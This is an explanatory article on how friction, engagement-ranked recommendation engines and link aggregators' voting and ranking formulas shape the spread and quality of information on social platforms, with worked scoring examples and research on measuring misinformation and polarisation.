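# Friction, recommendation engines and the quality of information on social platforms

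## What is friction on a social platform, and how is information quality measured?

Friction on a social platform is any design feature that makes an action take more effort, or that slows or limits the spread of what people post. Examples include a pop-up suggesting that users open an article before sharing it, a limit on forwarding messages, and a software rule that places a post where few people will scroll. Most large social media companies have worked to remove friction, at least the kind that users feel. They depend on advertising, which requires users' attention, so they make posting and reading as fast and easy as they can. They now rely on recommendation engines for much of this work. These are software that chooses and orders items for each user by predicting what that user will do. Critics argue that the lost effort was useful because it gave people a moment to think and gave poor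 material time to fade. Judging that argument requires knowing what counts as friction and how researchers measure the quality of what circulates.

Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *The case against efficiency*, define friction as design decisions that "encourage or oblige more effortful actions online or reduce their impact". One of their examples is Nextdoor, a platform for neighbors. In 2016 the company replaced the free-text box for reporting a "suspicious person" with a series of questions, and users who described someone only by race could not continue. Nextdoor reported that racial profiling fell by 75 percent and that users abandoned 50 percent more reports. The company never published these experiments, although former employees confirmed them to Garland and colleagues, and nobody outside the company can say how many of the abandoned reports were useful. For similar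 reasons, Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, insist that friction is a means, not an end.

### Kinds of friction

Three properties affect what a friction can achieve: whether users can see it, whether they can get past it, and whether it depends on the post's content. Garland and colleagues also sort frictions by how they work. Cognitive frictions interrupt a habit and prompt thought, as when a platform asks people to consider whether a headline is accurate. Structural frictions change how far or how fast content can move. Normative frictions appeal to a community's standards. The table classifies five examples.

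| Design feature | Visible? | Can users bypass it? | Depends on content? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's prompt to open an article before retweeting it | Yes | Yes | No | Cognitive |
| Twitter's warning before an apparently offensive reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Normative |
| Daily cap on connection requests at the dating site Coffee Meets Bagel | Yes | No | No | Structural |
| Facebook's demotion of groups that repeatedly post misinformation | Usually not | No | Yes | Structural |
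| A temporary brake on any post that spreads unusually fast | No | No | No | Structural |

A hidden friction gives users nothing to reflect on, so it can change what spreads but cannot make anyone more careful. The effect of a friction that users can bypass depends on how they respond, and some will learn to click through it. If a friction applies only to certain content, a person or a classifier has to decide which content. Frischmann and Benesch argue that US courts would apply a less demanding test to a law requiring content-neutral friction than to one that singled out particular speech.

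The definition is very wide, and Garland and colleagues call the concept "at times amorphous". If reduced reach counts as friction, then any feed that cannot show everything imposes friction on some posts. Demotion, which lowers a post's place without removing it, is an obvious case, but a post that the software never favoured would also count. It therefore helps to identify which step gets harder and for whom.

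### One link, three feeds

Suppose a woman reads a local newspaper's story about lead in school drinking water and wants other people to see it.

On a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, she pastes in the link, adds a line and presses a button. The post appears at the top of her followers' feeds and nowhere else. A follower who opens the app within a few minutes sees it at once, but one who comes back in the evening has to scroll through everything newer to find it. The story spreads further only if a follower sees the post and chooses to reshare it, which means passing it on to his own audience. Retweets and forwards are kinds of reshare.

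An engagement-ranked feed orders posts mainly by predicted clicks, replies, shares, likes or viewing time. Ranking does not change how much effort posting takes. The software estimates how likely each possible viewer is to react, and a follower who opens the feed in the evening may find the post at the top. On many such feeds, strangers may see it too. Lingering over a post can count in its favour, so readers can help spread it without deciding to. If the predicted reaction is weak, the post appears below the point where people stop scrolling, and usually nobody tells the person who posted it. Followers are not asked to make any extra effort to see the post, and they are unlikely to make any, because they do not know it exists.

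On a link aggregator, such as Reddit or Hacker News, she submits the link to a page of new submissions. Other users have to look through that page and vote the link up before most visitors will see it. Votes and age then determine its position on a page that is largely the same for everyone. A reader who likes the story cannot send it to a personal following, but can cast a vote that moves the link slightly for everyone. On the two feeds, a single enthusiast with a hundred thousand followers can give the story a large audience with one tap, whereas on an aggregator several people, most of them strangers to her, normally have to approve it first. Even a popular link moves down the page as it ages.

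### Reshares, cascades and the reproduction number

A cascade is the whole chain of reshares that starts from one post. Its growth depends on the reproduction number, R, a term borrowed from epidemiology, which here means the average number of new sharers each sharer produces. One original poster leads on average to R sharers, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R stays below 1, the expected total, including the original poster, is 1/(1 − R), which is five people when R is 0.8 and ten when it is 0.9. If R is above 1, the expected number of new sharers grows with every step until the cascade starts to run out of people who have not seen the post.

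R is roughly the number of people who see each share multiplied by the chance that each of them shares it too. Friction can reduce either factor, as when a forwarding limit cuts the audience or a prompt cuts the chance of sharing.

Cheng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?*, used Facebook's own records to study 98 of the largest cascades on the site between 2014 and 2016. Some took only a tap to join, while others took much more effort. In the Ice Bucket Challenge, for instance, people filmed themselves pouring ice water over their heads and then nominated friends to do the same. People took about 22 seconds on average to join a one-tap reshare cascade and around twelve hours to join one spread by nomination. Yet the nomination cascades in the sample were larger on average, and all the types had a reproduction number close to 1.8. Nominations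 reached far fewer people, but a much larger share of them joined, with about 6 exposures for each participant compared with about 79 in the reshare cascades.

So effort slows a cascade without necessarily stopping it. But this result does not carry over easily to platform friction. Cheng and colleagues chose cascades because they had become enormous, and only five of the 98 spread by nomination. People who ignored a friend's public challenge also risked losing face, which gave them a reason to make the effort. A pop-up adds effort without that social pressure, so it would probably lower R.

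R is hard to measure from outside the companies. Researchers usually cannot see which earlier post prompted a given reshare and must guess, often from who follows whom. According to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), the scope for error grows with the size of the cascade, and outsiders seldom have true records to check a reconstruction against. A high view count does not establish a high R, because a million people may have seen a post directly from one famous account, with hardly any chain of reshares.

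### Measuring information quality

Information quality here means how accurate and reliable content is. The most direct way to measure it is to have professional fact-checkers check individual items. They can check only a small fraction of daily posts, and a verdict of "true" does not mean that a story leaves readers better informed. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effect of more than 13,000 Facebook posts on Americans' willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), they found that unflagged posts that encouraged doubt about the vaccines had 46 times the impact of posts flagged as false. False posts persuaded more per view, but far fewer people saw them. One of the most viewed links was a true story, in a reputable newspaper, about a doctor who died shortly after vaccination. The estimate combines survey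 responses with AI predictions and does not track who was vaccinated. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that counting fact-checked falsehoods is a poor way to measure how misinformed people are.

Because checking individual items is slow, most large studies rate the source instead. A common choice is NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites on nine criteria. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings that together cover 11,520 sites. The correlations between sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, and Lin and colleagues conclude that experts broadly agree on which sites are better than others. Experts agree much less on where to draw the line for low quality. With a cut-off of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, 80 percent of the sites in one fact-checkers' list count as low quality,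 against 29 percent in the list from Ad Fontes Media, partly because the two lists cover different sites. The measured share of misinformation on a platform may therefore depend as much on the list used as on the platform itself.

Source ratings also treat every article on a site alike, though unreliable sites often reprint sound stories from news agencies. The ratings apply only to posts that link to a rated site, so they miss false claims written as plain text, as *Friends as Sensors* (2026) acknowledges. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* uses such ratings to compare seven platforms, but it leaves out YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, which are among the most widely used, because researchers could not collect individual users' posts there.

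Experiments tend to use a different measure, discernment, which is the gap between how readily people share true items and how readily they share false ones. Some studies apply the same idea to belief. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend discernment over counting false items alone, because people who share little of anything also share little that is false. They compute it as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. If people would share 40 percent of true headlines and 30 percent of false ones, discernment is 10 points. If a warning lowers those figures to 30 and 20 percent, people share less, but discernment is still 10 points. Discernment is often low without any intervention. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, put it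 at 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1 among participants who had received no prompt, so they were barely more willing to share true headlines than false ones.

When discernment is calculated by subtraction, friction can lower it without changing the mix of true and false posts in circulation. Suppose a delay halves all sharing, from 40 to 20 percent for true posts and from 30 to 15 percent for false ones. Discernment drops from 10 points to 5, but the ratio of true to false sharing stays the same. Guay and colleagues accept that relative measures are sometimes appropriate, and *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (2025) reports that both kinds are in use, so two experiments with identical data could report different results. The remedy is to examine the true and false figures separately as well, which Guay and colleagues also advise.

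Many experiments also show true and false headlines in equal numbers, although outright falsehoods are rare on real platforms. When *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* set the share of false headlines at 12.5, 20 or 50 percent, the difference between people's sharing of true and false headlines varied with that share. Measuring belief is also not a substitute for measuring sharing. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people deliberately share some headlines they have correctly identified as false, and *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) measures belief and sharing separately for that reason.

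Finally, researchers can ask users to judge quality. *Friends as Sensors* cites work in which ordinary people's ratings of how far they trust a news source tracked the assessments of professional fact-checkers. But those people were deliberately rating sources. A vote or a like is a looser judgement, and it may mean that the user found a post accurate or funny, or liked that it annoyed people they disagree with.

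### Attitudes as a separate outcome

Much of the worry about feeds concerns how they affect people's feelings about one another. The usual measure is affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. It differs from ideological polarisation, which is distance on the issues. McMurtrie, Philipp and colleagues (2024) note in *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale* that hostility can grow while positions don't change. Surveys most often use a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other 25 has a score of 55.

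That number can rise because people like their opponents less or because they like their own side more. McMurtrie and colleagues find the thermometer vague. In other surveys, respondents say whether opponents are honest or intelligent, or how they would feel if a son or daughter married one. Answers also depend on whom respondents have in mind. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* used ratings of six politicians, including Donald Trump and Joe Biden, but a person may detest those politicians and still get on well with neighbours who vote for them. *Measuring affective polarization* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that such seemingly harmless choices can produce substantially different results.

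None of these outcomes can be used as a measure of another. Garland and colleagues cite a simulation by Jahn and colleagues in which pauses and comprehension quizzes reduced the amount of sharing but had little effect on the quality of what was shared, unless the design also included cues about community standards. Higher-quality information also doesn't necessarily improve attitudes. For example, a feed made up entirely of accurate reports about the other party's worst behaviour would do well on every measure of quality described here, but would probably make its readers dislike that party more.

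## Do recommendation engines remove friction or move it?

An engagement-ranked feed takes almost no effort to read, because the posts are already chosen and ordered when the user opens the app. But the feed may be very hard to get into for the thousands of other people whose posts could have appeared there instead.

### Three ways for a post to reach people

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described three basic ways a post can travel. In a subscription model, a post goes only to the people who follow its author. In a network model, those followers can reshare it, so it may reach strangers for as long as people keep passing it on. In an algorithmic model, software shows the post to whoever seems likely to react, largely regardless of who follows whom.

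Facebook and Twitter both started with the subscription model, because at first neither let users reshare the posts in their feeds. Twitter then used an almost pure network model until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. TikTok's For You page is the best-known algorithmic feed. In 2023 Narayanan saw the large platforms moving from the network model towards the algorithmic one, though he stressed that nearly all of them mixed the three models.

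Following an account on X or Facebook still improves the chance of seeing its posts, but doesn't guarantee it. X (2026), formerly Twitter, explains in the public description of its For You feed that one component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows and another looks for posts from accounts they don't. The software then ranks both groups together. On Facebook, Meta first ranks posts from friends, groups and followed pages, then mixes in recommended posts and advertisements.

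### How the software fills a feed

X is the easiest large platform to study from outside. In 2023 it became the first major platform to release its scoring formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. A January 2026 release showed the structure of the current system, but heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that it left unclear how the software judged content. X published the weights as well in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

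When a user opens the feed, the system loads a record of what they recently liked, shared and replied to, then gathers candidates, the posts that might appear. Finding candidates among followed accounts is simple. To find them among strangers, a model turns the user's history and each post into separate lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. Narayanan reduces the logic of most such systems to the question of how similar users reacted to similar posts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside reading of the August code, puts the number of candidates at a few thousand.

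Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words. For each remaining post, a second model predicts how likely the user is to take each of many actions. X listed fifteen of them in May, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post. JOPR counted about sixty in August. The software combines the predictions into one score, adjusts it, and keeps the 50 highest-scoring posts. A last check removes spam, violent material and deleted posts, and the user gets 35. The other 15 are spares to replace any posts removed by the last check.

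Facebook's system has the same basic structure. Meta uses thousands of signals, such as how long someone spends looking at photos, and more than 100 prediction models. Some of its predictions reflect quality more closely than clicks do. Meta surveys users on whether posts were worth their time and uses the answers to predict which other posts they would find worthwhile. It also predicts whether a user will find a linked news article informative. Unlike X's description, Meta's omits the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much the system favors an informative article over one that merely starts an argument.

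### The score

The core of the calculation is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

Each P is the predicted probability that a particular user will take an action if the post appears in their feed, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. The weights are positive for actions such as replying and negative for actions such as reporting. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights.

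Two posts discuss the earlier story about lead in school drinking water. One gives the test results and links to the newspaper. The other accuses the school board of poisoning children on purpose and calls anyone who disagrees an idiot. The weights and probabilities below are invented.

| Action | Weight | Calm post: probability | Calm post: points | Angry post: probability | Angry post: points |
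|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 5% | 0.50 |
| Reshare | 8 | 2% | 0.16 | 1.5% | 0.12 |
| Report | −100 | 0.01% | −0.01 | 0.1% | −0.10 |
| Score | | | 0.35 | | 0.56 |

The angry post ranks above the calm one, although this user is less likely to like or reshare it and ten times as likely to report it. Nearly all of its score comes from replies, and a furious reply counts as much as a grateful one. The ranking also depends on the reply weight, which somebody chose. If that weight were below 4.75, the calm post would rank first.

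In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by what it called "meaningful social interactions", hoping to show people more from friends and family. Internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen show that a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 Facebook found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this correction backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, but he had no measurements from after the change.

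X had a similar problem. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. X responded by giving more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts. Bier called this a 15-fold boost, but JOPR found that the code adds 15 to a base weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, and only for original posts between people who follow each other. In the invented example, a fourfold reply weight would raise the calm post's score to 0.65 if it came from such a friend, enough to rank it above the angry post from a stranger. Bier also said the change had cut ragebait roughly tenfold, though Engadget's reporter had not noticed any such improvement.

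According to JOPR, X's formula multiplies each published weight by the chance that this viewer will take the action, not by the number of likes or reports a post has received. People therefore misread the August weights, 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, when they concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to make any difference. Rarity also helps explain why copying a post's link had 40 times the weight of a like. If a user has a 4 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.1 percent chance of copying its link, each action adds 0.02 to the score.

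### What the engine makes easier

Recommendation engines save readers most of the work of searching. Narayanan gives the example of restaurants in Princeton, New Jersey, where he lives. The town is too small for anyone to run a food account about it, so he has no such account to follow. TikTok can still find him videos of Princeton restaurants by people who mostly post about other things, because it has recorded his interest in Princeton and in food. Recommendations also let new users start reading without first choosing whom to follow.

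Recommendation engines also remove the end of the feed. Someone who reads only the accounts they follow eventually reaches posts they saw on their last visit, but an engine that draws on the whole platform and leaves out what the user has already seen can always supply another post.

The biggest change for a post is that it can spread without anyone choosing to share it. A post that hardly anyone reshares would soon stop spreading on a network, but a recommendation engine can still show it to a million strangers, and to more if they watch to the end. The reproduction number therefore describes less of how content spreads on these feeds than on the older networks.

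Companies have good technical reasons to rely on such effortless signals. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained their system on completed viewings rather than thumbs-up ratings because viewings were far more plentiful. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. He objects that these records capture reflexes. A viewer may swipe past a medical expert's reminder about flu shots because the expert doesn't look the part, then linger over an angry video and regret it later. The industry calls this approach "frictionless design", and Narayanan argues that it treats people's capacity to resist an impulse as a problem to solve.

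X is moving further in this direction. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that Musk, X's owner, announced two changes to the recommendation software in October 2026, meant to make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that the company is developing models that better predict viewing time and whether a user will finish reading, but that the effect on feeds is uncertain. Viewing time already counted in August, when its weight was 0.004 per predicted second. Taken at face value, that made ten seconds of viewing worth as much as an 8 percent chance of a like. Finishing a long post takes more attention than liking it, so the new models might promote some worthwhile writing, but they might equally promote posts that people stare at in disbelief.

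The effort an action takes may still be useful to the engine as evidence of what people value. JOPR suggests that likes have a low weight partly because they take one tap, while sharing a post takes a stronger decision. If so, a design that makes every action effortless also makes those actions weaker evidence.

### What stays hard, and what gets harder

With a few thousand candidates for 35 places, only about one post in a hundred gets in each time a user loads the feed. Instagram reported that its users were already missing 70 percent of the posts in their feeds by 2016, before it introduced ranking, so ranking did not create this shortage. It did change how the platform rations attention. A chronological feed gives every post a brief turn at the top, but a ranked feed may leave out a post with a weak prediction altogether, so even a follower who keeps scrolling may not find it.

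X then adds rules of its own. JOPR found that the software multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from strangers and for replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. Reshares, which spread all content in the network model, therefore start at a disadvantage. The software also penalizes frequent posting. An author's best-placed post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent, the third about 44 percent, and later ones fall towards a floor of 25 percent. This rule works against a habit that ranking encourages. Creators can't predict which posts will take off, so some publish a lot, even at lower quality, in the hope that a few will.

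X gives newcomers some help. In August it could lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a user's feed. Peter Mick, who read the latest code, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December the follower limit was 50,000 and X tried the posts only on people who read their language. An unknown author on a network used to need somebody with an audience to take notice, but on X can now reach a small audience of strangers without anyone's help. However, each feed has only one such place, and many authors compete for it.

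Demotion is harder for users to detect. Meta predicts whether each post is problematic and, if so, ranks it lower. Followers can still find the post in principle, and its author cannot easily tell demotion from bad luck. Narayanan simulated the effect on a post spreading through a network. Cutting its chance of being seen by 10 percent made almost no difference, but a 20 percent cut reduced its reach tenfold. The likely explanation is the reproduction number. If it starts at 1.2, a 10 percent cut lowers it to 1.08 and the post keeps spreading, but a 20 percent cut lowers it to 0.96 and the spread dies out. Real networks are less tidy, and the size of the effect on actual platforms has to be measured.

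X applies stricter standards to posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. According to JOPR, following an author exempts that author's posts from 26 checks. Some of these checks use classifiers that X has set to catch as much spam as possible, even though they also catch some innocent posts. X accepts those mistakes when it recommends strangers' posts, but not when the user has chosen to follow the author. An author's followers can therefore see a post that appears in no one else's feed.

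Many people who post links suspect that platforms limit the reach of links. The published code only partly supports this. Mick found a rule imposing a 70 percent cut on strangers' posts that draw far more link clicks than usual, or more than seven reposts for every hundred likes, but X had switched it off. Even without such a rule, links may suffer if the software rewards time spent on a post, because the minutes a reader spends on a newspaper's website may not count. X also predicts whether a user will open a link, so the net effect is unclear.

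JOPR and Mick both used AI to work through the code, and their accounts quickly become outdated. The weight for a predicted tap on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, with three other values in between. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs exactly the code it publishes. For example, Mick found that X had begun to check posts for labels that mark them as fishing for replies. A post with such a label should lose all its reply points, but the final switch for that rule is not in the public code.

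### A friction remover or a hidden brake?

Michael Mignano, a technology executive and investor who co-founded the podcast company Anchor, argues in *The End of Social Media and the Rise of Recommendation Media* (2022) that recommendation engines remove obstacles. Social networks, he says, guaranteed an audience to whoever had the most followers, however dull their posts were, whereas an engine lets the best content win and wastes very little of the reader's time. The Princeton example partly supports him, since both the reader and the videos' makers gain. But by the "best" content he means whatever captures the most attention, so his claim about quality is true by definition, and the angry post in the worked example would also count as the best.

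Mignano also approves of a system that is the opposite of frictionless. He writes that because nobody is owed an audience any longer, a platform can simply decline to recommend unwanted material, and creators can do little about it. He expects this to reduce the need for moderators. The platform can limit a post's spread very effectively without removing it or telling its author.

Calling the whole engine a brake goes too far, though, because friction would then include every failure to promote a post. Another Knight First Amendment Institute essay, on algorithmic amplification, points out that boosting some content can be said to suppress the rest in relative terms. It also warns against measuring amplification as a departure from a baseline feed, because that treats the baseline as neutral. Even a chronological feed favours people who post often and at busy hours.

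A narrower test is to ask what would happen to a post if the company dropped a particular rule. When a post ranks below another because its predicted engagement is lower, that is ordinary competition for limited places. The 0.75 multiplier, the 26 extra checks and Meta's demotions are frictions in the strict sense, because each places a post lower than its predicted engagement alone would. They are selective, and most users cannot see them or get around them.

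On that test, engines remove some friction for readers and move some to people who post. Readers have less to do than they did on any earlier kind of feed. People who post can no longer count on their followers having a chance to see what they write, and their view counts vary enormously. A study that Narayanan cites found that an account's most-viewed TikTok video typically had 64 times as many views as its median one. On YouTube, where subscriptions play a larger part, the figure was 40. The two sites differ in many other ways, and popularity is also uneven on networks, so ranking probably accounts for only part of these differences.

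The old frictions had little to do with accuracy either. A chronological feed buries a careful report as quickly as a rumour. But when a story needed people to pass it on, each of them had a chance to judge whether it was worth sharing, even if many didn't take it. In an engagement-ranked feed, the main obstacle to a story's spread is a prediction that it will get little engagement, and a false story that people can't stop looking at doesn't face that obstacle. Some of X's predictions may not reflect what its users want. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the feed treats outrage as a sign of interest.

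Hidden friction can still change how people behave once they learn or guess how it works. A former social media producer for Fox News recalled that the team deliberately posted divisive material because it drew comments. X's labels for posts that fish for replies target the same tactic. X has also made some of its friction less secret. Users who have posted at least ten times in a month can go to a settings page called "Under the Hood" and download a file that shows whether X has labeled their account or posts. X doesn't give readers a similar list of the posts its software kept from them.

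### Choosing a different feed

Users can adjust these systems or bypass them, with some effort. On Facebook, tapping "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily raises or lowers the scores of a post and others like it, and another setting changes how strongly Meta demotes problematic material. A separate Feeds tab puts the newest posts first. However, Facebook's Home tab shows the ranked feed, and the For You feed is the default on X. Anyone who wants chronological order has to know that it exists and go to it, and this small friction favours the ranked feed.

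European law makes it somewhat easier to avoid personalised recommendations. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. For each recommendation engine, they must offer at least one option that works without profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess characteristics such as someone's interests or behaviour. Article 27 requires platforms to let users switch between the available options at any time, directly from the part of the service where the ranked posts appear. The Act does not require the option without profiling to be the default or to show posts in chronological order. A list of the most popular posts in the country would satisfy the rule on profiling and could still favour whatever provokes the most reactions.

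Some people would rather have a better recommendation engine than none. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, present MySky, a Bluesky feed that lets users inspect and change its ranking. Such tools give users back the control that a default feed takes away, along with some of the work it saves them.

It is hard to tell from surveys how many people want that control. In the US, 46 percent prefer chronological feeds and 26 percent prefer algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, 38 percent prefer chronological feeds and 44 percent prefer algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) takes this reversal as a sign that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it, but people who already like algorithmic feeds may simply spend more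 time on them. Age may also play a part, since Sky TG24 reports a strong link between age and the preference for chronological order. A single survey can't separate these explanations, and what people tell a pollster may differ from what they would choose with both feeds in front of them. The reversal matters commercially because heavy users see the most advertisements and leave the most data for the engine to learn from. A company that judges its feed by total activity will therefore give their preferences much more weight than those of the larger group that would prefer the newest posts first.

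## How do link aggregators slow and sort what is posted?

Link aggregators also rank posts with software, but unlike engagement-ranked feeds, they rely mostly on deliberate votes and a shared page, and users can't reshare posts to followers. Posting is about as easy as on Facebook or X, so most of the friction comes between submitting a post and reaching a large audience.

### Getting onto the front page

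On Slashdot, a technology news site, readers send in stories and paid editors choose which ones to run. According to Lampe and Resnick's *Slash(dot) and Burn* (2004), the editors picked about two dozen a day in 2003 and wrote a one-paragraph summary of each with a link to the original. Slashdot still works this way.

Digg, which Kevin Rose founded in 2004, let users choose the stories. According to Fortune (2025), they could "digg" a link to push it up or "bury" it, and the site had 40 million monthly users at its peak. Voters let through far more stories than Slashdot's editors did. Peixoto's *digg_votes* documents 3,553 stories that reached Digg's front page during about a month in 2009, more than a hundred a day.

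Reddit followed in 2005 and divided its site into communities called subreddits, each run by volunteer moderators. *What Is Reddit?*, a guide to the site, explains that some moderators enforce very strict rules by removing posts and banning users. A new link has to satisfy a subreddit's moderators and attract votes from its members. Popular Science's *Custom feeds and other tricks to make you a better Redditor* describes how readers can sort posts by New, Hot or Top. The people who browse New do much of the early sorting for everyone else.

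Hacker News, a programmers' forum owned by the startup investor Y Combinator, ranks all its links together for the 30 places on its front page, rather than dividing them into subreddits.

### Slashdot's limited votes

Slashdot's editors could choose the stories, but they couldn't keep up with the comments. The median story in 2003 received 257 comments, and some received a thousand or more. In early 1999, the site's founder, Rob Malda, began testing a system in which about 400 readers scored other people's comments from −1 to 5. He said in a Slashdot announcement that March that moderators could not score their own comments and that opening an account did not make someone a moderator. He had already removed about 15 moderators for abuse.

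By 2003 the software was choosing moderators from among users with high karma, a reputation score based partly on others' ratings of their comments. It gave each moderator five points to use within three days. Each point moved a comment up or down by one and carried a label such as "Insightful" or "Troll". Comments normally started at 1, but anonymous ones started at 0 and those from users with especially high karma could start at 2. By default, readers saw top-level comments that scored at least 1 and replies that scored at least 4. Other users, called meta-moderators, then rated individual moderations as fair or unfair.

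Slashdot moderators with five points each had to decide which comments deserved them, whereas Facebook users can like as many posts as they want. Lampe and Resnick tested how well Slashdot's moderation worked using two months of logs from the summer of 2003, which contained 489,948 comments, 293,608 moderations and almost 1.6 million meta-moderations. In that period, 24,069 people moderated, typically seven times each. Paid staff had unlimited points but made only 2.4 percent of the moderations. About one comment in ten finished with a score of 4 or 5, so a reader in a hurry could skip most of the discussion.

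Meta-moderators agreed with 92 percent of the moderations they judged. They accepted 94 percent of decisions to raise a comment's score but only 77 percent of decisions to lower one. These rates may be slightly inflated, because meta-moderators saw the moderator's label before giving their own opinion. They also measure shared standards rather than accuracy. A well-written but false comment could reach a score of 5 as "Insightful", and meta-moderators who believed it would call that fair.

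The scores often came late. Half of a typical story's comments arrived within 174 minutes. Comments that received any moderation waited a median of 83 minutes for the first one, and more than 40 percent of those that reached a score of 4 took longer than 174 minutes to get there. Moderators pushed poor comments down to 0 or below in a median of 28 minutes, but took a median of 148 minutes to raise others to 4. The difference is partly arithmetic, since a comment that starts at 1 needs one downward point to reach 0 but three upward points to reach 4.

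Moderators also overlooked people who joined a discussion late. They scored 59 percent of the comments in the first fifth of a discussion and only 7 percent of those in the last fifth. The gap remained when Lampe and Resnick took account of the author's karma and anonymity and the comment's length, though late comments may have been worse because other people had already made the obvious points. Among comments that were moderated, early ones waited a median of 22 minutes and late ones 288. Moderators also reversed 33 percent of unfair downgrades to early comments but only 12 percent of those to late ones, which suggests that few moderators were still reading.

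Lampe and Resnick also argue that comments with low starting scores received too little attention, but their evidence is mixed. Moderators scored only 9 percent of the comments that started at −1, compared with 30 percent of those that started at 2. However, when moderators did score a comment with a low starting score, they did so sooner, after a median of 37 minutes rather than 108. Lampe and Resnick state this last result backwards in their text.

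Moderators often left each other's mistakes uncorrected, reversing only 40 percent of the downgrades that at least two-thirds of meta-moderators called unfair. Comments with the lowest scores were the least likely to recover, probably because moderators, like other readers, could hide them. Giving early moderators more power would bring good comments to the top sooner, but Lampe and Resnick expected it to produce more errors. They proposed a special view for moderators that would keep new comments visible until enough people had looked at them. This would have meant slightly more work for the volunteers who kept the system running.

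### Weighing votes against age

A front page sorted by votes alone would show the same old favourites every day, so aggregators also take age into account. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, recorded the top 60 stories on Hacker News every minute for several days and found that their order mostly matched this formula:

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

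Subtracting 1 removes the submitter's own vote. Before penalties, a story with 20 votes after one hour scores 19^0.8 / 3^1.8, or about 1.46. A story with 100 votes after five hours scores 99^0.8 / 7^1.8, or about 1.19. The newer story ranks higher with a fifth of the votes. Age also has the larger exponent, so a story that keeps collecting votes at a steady rate still sinks eventually.

Reddit's "hot" ranking, from the years when the company published its code, adds the two elements instead of dividing one by the other. For a link with more upvotes than downvotes, the formula is:

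hot = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + seconds / 45,000

The seconds run from a fixed moment in December 2005 to when the link was submitted. A link's score therefore doesn't fall as the link ages, but newer links start with higher scores. Multiplying a link's net votes by ten adds 1 to its score, and so does submitting it 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later. A link posted at noon with 10 net votes ties with one posted at 11:30 the night before with 100, and with one posted at 11 the previous morning with 1,000. A link with ten more downvotes than upvotes loses a point and ranks as though it were 12.5 hours older.

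The next table shows how many votes a link needs at different ages to rank equally with a one-hour-old link that has 20 votes. The figures come from the two formulas without penalties, and those for Reddit are net votes.

| Age of link | Hacker News | Reddit's old "hot" ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 20 |
| 5 hours | 129 | 42 |
| 24 hours | about 2,450 | about 1,380 |
| 48 hours | about 10,700 | about 115,000 |

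Hacker News's ranking formula penalizes a link's age more than Reddit's does during the first day, but Reddit's penalty is larger by the end of the second. Under both formulas, a link needs exceptional support to stay near the top for long, whether or not it is true. A correction posted the next day has the advantage of being new, but many people who saw the original may have stopped looking by then.

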